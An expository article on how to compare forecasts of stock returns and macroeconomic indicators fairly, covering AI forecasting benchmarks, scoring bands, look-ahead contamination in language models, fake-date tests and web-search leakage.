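Some tests count a forecast as correct if it falls within a set percentage margin of the outcome. *FINDEEPFORECAST* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule in a live benchmark for AI systems. The benchmark had new questions about companies and eight economies every week from late October 2025. The margin is 1% for stock indices and most macroeconomic indicators, and 0.1% for interest rates and exchange rates.

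The difficulty of such a test depends mostly on how far a series typically moves relative to the width of the band. The table shows how often a no-change forecast would pass if changes were normally distributed around zero.

| Series | Typical change (standard deviation) | Band | No-change forecast passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock index, one week ahead | 2.2% | 1% | 35% |
| Stock index, one month ahead | 4.6% | 1% | 17% |
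| Exchange rate, one week ahead | 1.1% | 0.1% | 7% |
| VIX, one week ahead | 15% | 1% | 5% |

The stock index figures assume an annual volatility of 16%, and the exchange rate and VIX figures are rough but realistic. By this measure, the index is seven times as easy to forecast as its expected volatility, even though volatility, unlike returns, is persistent.

A forecast of the consumer price level would nearly always be within 1% of the outcome, because US prices rarely change by 1% in a month. The inflation rate is much harder to forecast that closely. If someone expects prices to rise by 3.0% over a year and they rise by 2.7%, the forecast of the price level is off by only 0.3%, but the forecast of the inflation rate is off by 11%. The economists who predicted 4.1% unemployment for November 2026 would also have missed the 1% band, since the outcome was 4.0% and the band would have been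 0.04 points on either side.

Comparing these scores fairly requires knowing whether each indicator is a level or a rate. Li and colleagues list the consumer price index and gross domestic product without specifying whether they mean levels or rates, though elsewhere they give GDP growth as an example. The horizon matters too, because the macroeconomic questions require forecasts a week, a month or a quarter ahead.

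Li and colleagues tested 13 AI systems on 1,394 questions over ten weeks. OpenAI's o3-deep-research, an agent that plans and carries out long web searches, did best, with 39.5% correct, followed by Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research with 39.4%. The table shows the results for these two and GPT-5.

| System | All questions | Yes-or-no events | Numerical macroeconomic forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-deep-research | 39.5% | 78.9% | 21.3% |
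| Sonar Deep Research | 39.4% | 79.2% | 23.7% |
| GPT-5 with search | 36.0% | 76.3% | 11.1% |
| GPT-5 without search | 25.0% | 67.5% | 4.1% |

Li and colleagues conclude that precise numerical forecasting is intrinsically harder than predicting events. They may be right, but these scores can't show it, because random guessing gets about half of all yes-or-no questions right, while a very good numerical forecast can be marked wrong for falling outside a narrow band. About a third of Sonar's macroeconomic errors were on three-month government yields. In one case, it predicted 1.35% for a Chinese Treasury bill that yielded 1.2885%, an error of about 0.06 percentage points when the limit was 0.0013.

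The mix of questions also affects the overall scores. Li and colleagues report that most systems did best in information-rich markets such as the US and China, but o3-deep-research got 41% right in the US and 51% in Germany. Numerical questions made up 86% of the American set and only 46% of the German one. If the system had been equally good in every country, this mix would have produced scores of 33% in the US and 54% in Germany. It therefore did better than expected in the US, as Li and colleagues suggest. Scores also rose over the ten weeks as companies finished reporting their results and the share of numerical questions fell.

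### Up-or-down questions

A forecaster can do well on questions about whether a number will rise or fall just by knowing which answer is more common. For more than nine years before the pandemic, the US gained jobs every month, so "up" was always the right answer for payrolls. Stocks also rise in most months, but much less reliably. In 2026, average job gains were close to zero, so the same question about payrolls became hard.

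The wording of a forecast question can also create predictability. Even if returns are pure noise, someone asked "Will next month's stock return be higher than this month's?" will be right 75% of the time by answering "no" after an above-average month and "yes" after a below-average one. If all months are ranked from 0 to 100 by return, those in the better half have an average rank of 75, so a randomly chosen next month has a 75% chance of being worse.

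The same strategy works less well for persistent series. If a series follows an AR(1) with normally distributed shocks, the best possible share of correct answers is

½ + arcsin(√((1 − φ)/2)) / π

with the angle in radians.

| Monthly persistence φ | R² of the best forecast of next month's value | Best possible share right on "higher than this month?" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 75% |
| 0.50 | 25% | 67% |
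| 0.90 | 81% | 57% |
| 0.98 | 96% | 53% |

Scoring forecasts by their closeness to the actual value ranks the series in the opposite order from scoring them by whether they get the direction of change right. The next value of a very persistent series will be close to the current one, but it could easily be on either side. A benchmark with questions about whether unemployment and the stock return will be higher next month than this month could therefore make returns look more predictable than unemployment. This is also part of the reason ForecastBench's economic questions seemed so hard.

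### Horizons, frequencies and revisions

A fair comparison uses forecast errors in the same units and over the same horizon. At an annual volatility of 16%, a no-change forecast of a stock index is typically off by 1% over a day and 8% over a quarter. In the S&P 500 benchmark, its average error was 0.8% a day. An error of 1.5 percentage points in a forecast of next quarter's annualized GDP growth is only about 0.4% of the quarter's output, which is smaller than that daily index error even though its horizon was about 60 trading days longer.

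Even forecasts for the same month can have different horizons. An investor who forecasts November's return on October 31 knows the index's level that day. An economist who forecasts November's payroll growth on the same date has figures only up to September, since the October report comes out in early November. The economist's forecast is two months beyond the latest data. If payroll growth has a φ of 0.5, the extra month lowers the attainable R² from 25% to 6%. By late November, the economist has the October report and weekly data on unemployment claims, so the task is closer to nowcasting. A fair test therefore requires both forecasts to be made on the same date.

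Revisions affect only the economic data in this comparison. Suppose true payroll growth varies from month to month with a standard deviation of 100,000 jobs, and the first estimate adds an unrelated error with a standard deviation of 60,000. A forecaster who knew the true figure every month would have an R² of only 74% when scored against the first estimates. Another forecaster who was good at predicting the survey's errors could score higher on the first release and lower on the final figures.

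Either the first official release or a later revision can be a reasonable target for payroll forecasts. A trader needs to predict the first release because prices react to it, while a central bank cares more about how many jobs there really are. Results for different targets aren't comparable. Zhao and colleagues score language models against the first release, while Carriero and colleagues use the figures available about six months later, so their payroll results measure somewhat different abilities.

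### Look-ahead contamination in language models

A language model tested on past events may be recalling the answers from its training data. In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) asked GPT-4o for past values of stock indices and economic statistics, giving it little more than the series name and date. The model's training data ended in October 2023. The table compares its answers for 1990 to September 2023 with those for the following 17 months.

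| GPT-4o's answers | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 daily level: average error | 0.61% | 16.87% |
| S&P 500 monthly return: direction right | 85% | 42% |
| Unemployment rate: average error | 0.03 points | 0.26 points |
| Unemployment rate: direction right | 83% | 31% |
| Inflation: average error | 0.04 points | 0.38 points |

The monthly results after the cutoff cover only 12 to 17 months, so their exact values are unreliable. Before the cutoff, the model seemed to predict the direction of monthly stock returns as well as that of unemployment. A test on only those years would not have revealed the gap between the domains.

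Measuring error on index levels can also hide the contamination. When Lopez-Lira and colleagues gave the model the index's previous two daily levels, its average error was 0.50% before the cutoff and 0.64% after it. The two errors are close, but the share of days on which the model got the direction right fell from 81% to 54%. A no-change forecast would have an average error of about 0.64% in a market with an annual volatility of 13%.

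The model's recall was better for some periods than others. Its average error on payrolls was 66% for the whole period before the cutoff but rounded to zero for the last nine years before it. Recall can also vary by topic. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) describes a test on 100 past events from the prediction market Kalshi. Models' recall was most reliable for entertainment events, although GPT-5 was correct about every economic event it reported recalling. Contamination can therefore raise scores by different amounts in different domains, even for the same model.

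Instructing a model to ignore later data does not solve the problem of memorized outcomes. Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to ignore everything after 2010 and predict whether quarterly GDP growth would exceed 2.5%. It was right 97.6% of the time before 2010 and 98.0% afterward. For the few quarters after its training data ended, it was right 40% of the time.

Removing names and dates does not reliably stop a language model from recognizing a text either. GPT-4o identified the correct month and year from a single day's *Wall Street Journal* front-page headlines 90% of the time for dates before its training cutoff. It also recognized a conference call by the furniture company Ethan Allen with the names, numbers, places and dates removed.

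Lopez-Lira and colleagues argue that once a model has seen an outcome, nobody can tell from its answer whether it could have forecast that outcome. The model may have recalled a correct answer from memory, and a wrong answer doesn't prove that it had forgotten. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) is less pessimistic and offers a way to diagnose the bias without trying to remove it.

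### Fake-date tests

In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) checked whether models obey an instruction to ignore later events. In one example, the prompt gives the date as May 15, 2005, provides the latest interest rate, inflation and GDP growth, and asks for the interest rate a year later. It tells the model to use no other knowledge from after May 2002. A second prompt keeps the numbers and the instruction but gives the date as February 15, 2030. If the model uses only the numbers and its knowledge up to 2002, changing the date should not change its forecast.

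Eliseev and Seleznev compared the answers of three language models, Kimi-K2 Instruct, Qwen3 Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.1, to prompts with real and fake dates. The models forecast the Federal Reserve's interest rate, inflation and GDP growth for 80 quarterly dates from 2005 to 2025, answering each prompt 100 times. For all three models and all three indicators, the answers with real and fake dates differed by more than chance could explain.

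The differences were largest around the financial crisis and the pandemic. In November 2008, GDP growth was 0.8%, inflation 3.7% and the interest rate 1%. When the prompt gave the real date, the models usually treated these numbers as signs that a recession was starting. With the date changed to 2030, their responses put more emphasis on inflation, and they forecast higher growth, inflation and interest rates.

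A second test moved the knowledge limit up to the forecast date, as in an ordinary test on past data, and all three models failed it too. This failure is harder to interpret because any economist in November 2008 knew there was a financial crisis, so a model that uses this knowledge isn't necessarily using information from after the forecast date. But a model won't have such background for events after its training unless someone provides it, so its accuracy on past data may overstate its future accuracy. In one case, Qwen3 clearly did use later information. Asked to answer as a forecaster in August 2008, it mentioned the sharp fall in oil prices in late 2008 and early 2009.

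A model might also react to the year 2030 itself. Eliseev and Seleznev checked this with other future dates up to 2035 and usually found much smaller differences, although Qwen3's GDP forecasts varied with the season. They warn that a model could pass the tests and still be biased. The tests covered only economic indicators, so they can't show whether contamination is worse for these indicators or for stock returns.

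### Leakage through web search

A model with web access can look up the answer to an old question even if it never saw it in training. Cai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Temporal Search and Reasoning*, had Kimi-K2.5 answer old questions from the forecasting site Manifold. They sampled 200 attempts with ordinary web search and another 200 with a filter that removed pages dated later than three days before the outcome.

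Without the filter, 181 of the 200 attempts brought up pages that were too recent. Only 7% of attempts were free of any later information, compared with 88.5% with the filter. Some of the remaining attempts with the filter brought up pages with an early date but later content, which can happen when a site updates an old article. Accuracy was roughly 5% to 25% lower with the filter, depending on the type of question.

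Live tests avoid both problems. As a check, Zhao and colleagues had their models keep producing estimates for five days after the official release, and these quickly moved to the published figure. A researcher who repeated the test a week late would therefore have found almost perfect nowcasts.

### How to make a fair comparison

A sound comparison of forecasts in the two domains can follow these steps.

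1. Choose stationary targets, such as stock returns, payroll growth and the change in the unemployment rate. Define them exactly in advance, including whether inflation is monthly or annual and which release counts.
2. Have all forecasters answer on the same date and look equally far ahead.
3. Collect the forecasts before the outcomes are known. In a test on past data, use only the data vintages public at the time, and don't include language models trained on later data.
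4. Compare each series with a naive benchmark that suits it, such as the historical average for returns and an AR(1) for payroll growth.
5. Report a skill score, such as out-of-sample R², with a range of uncertainty.
6. Estimate what the forecasts are worth to someone who has to make a decision.

The choice of benchmark can change the result even if the comparison is otherwise fair. Suppose payroll growth has a monthly standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points and a φ of 0.5, while index returns have a standard deviation of 4.6 points and a φ of zero. The table shows scores for the best possible one-month-ahead forecast of each series based only on its past values.

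| Measure | Payroll growth | Index returns | Apparently easier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resulting level within 1% of the outcome | Almost 100% | 17% | Payrolls |
| R² against repeating last month's change | 25% | 50% | Index |
| R² against the historical average | 25% | 0% | Payrolls |

In the middle row, returns look twice as forecastable as payroll growth because the benchmark, repeating last month's return, is a poor forecast. Its squared error is twice that of the historical average, so predicting the average gives an R² of 50% without any skill.

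The last row is the right row for comparing the two series, since it shows how much of each series' variation people can forecast. It doesn't measure a forecaster's skill, because anyone can fit an AR(1) to payrolls. A better way to judge forecasters is to compare their forecasts with those of the most accurate simple model for each series.

### Uncertainty and value

Small differences in skill take a long time to confirm. A forecaster who gets 53% of even-odds questions right needs about 1,100 independent questions to score two standard errors above 50%, while one who gets 67% right needs 36. A fair test may therefore need to run much longer for stocks than for employment.

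Zhao and colleagues report confidence intervals for this reason. Adding a commercial tool for financial analysis raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from −0.080 to −0.055, but they could not rule out chance.

The most accurate forecaster isn't always the most useful. Suppose one forecaster always predicts the average stock return, which doesn't help an investor decide when to buy. Another makes predictions that vary as much as actual returns and have a correlation of 0.1 with them. The first has an R² of zero and the second has an R² of −80%. But an investor could shrink the second forecaster's predictions to a tenth of their distance from the average and get an R² of 1%, which would almost double the investor's average excess return. The right amount to shrink them is hard to estimate, though, when the correlation is that weak.

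The value of a forecast also depends on what other people already know. An employer or a central bank can benefit from an accurate payroll forecast that everyone else has, but a trader usually can't. In Zhao and colleagues' simulated bets on Polymarket, a correct one-dollar bet earned 25 cents when contracts cost 80 cents and four dollars when they cost 20 cents, because a dollar bought more contracts at the lower price. The same economic forecast could therefore be worth sixteen times as much when most traders disagreed with it.
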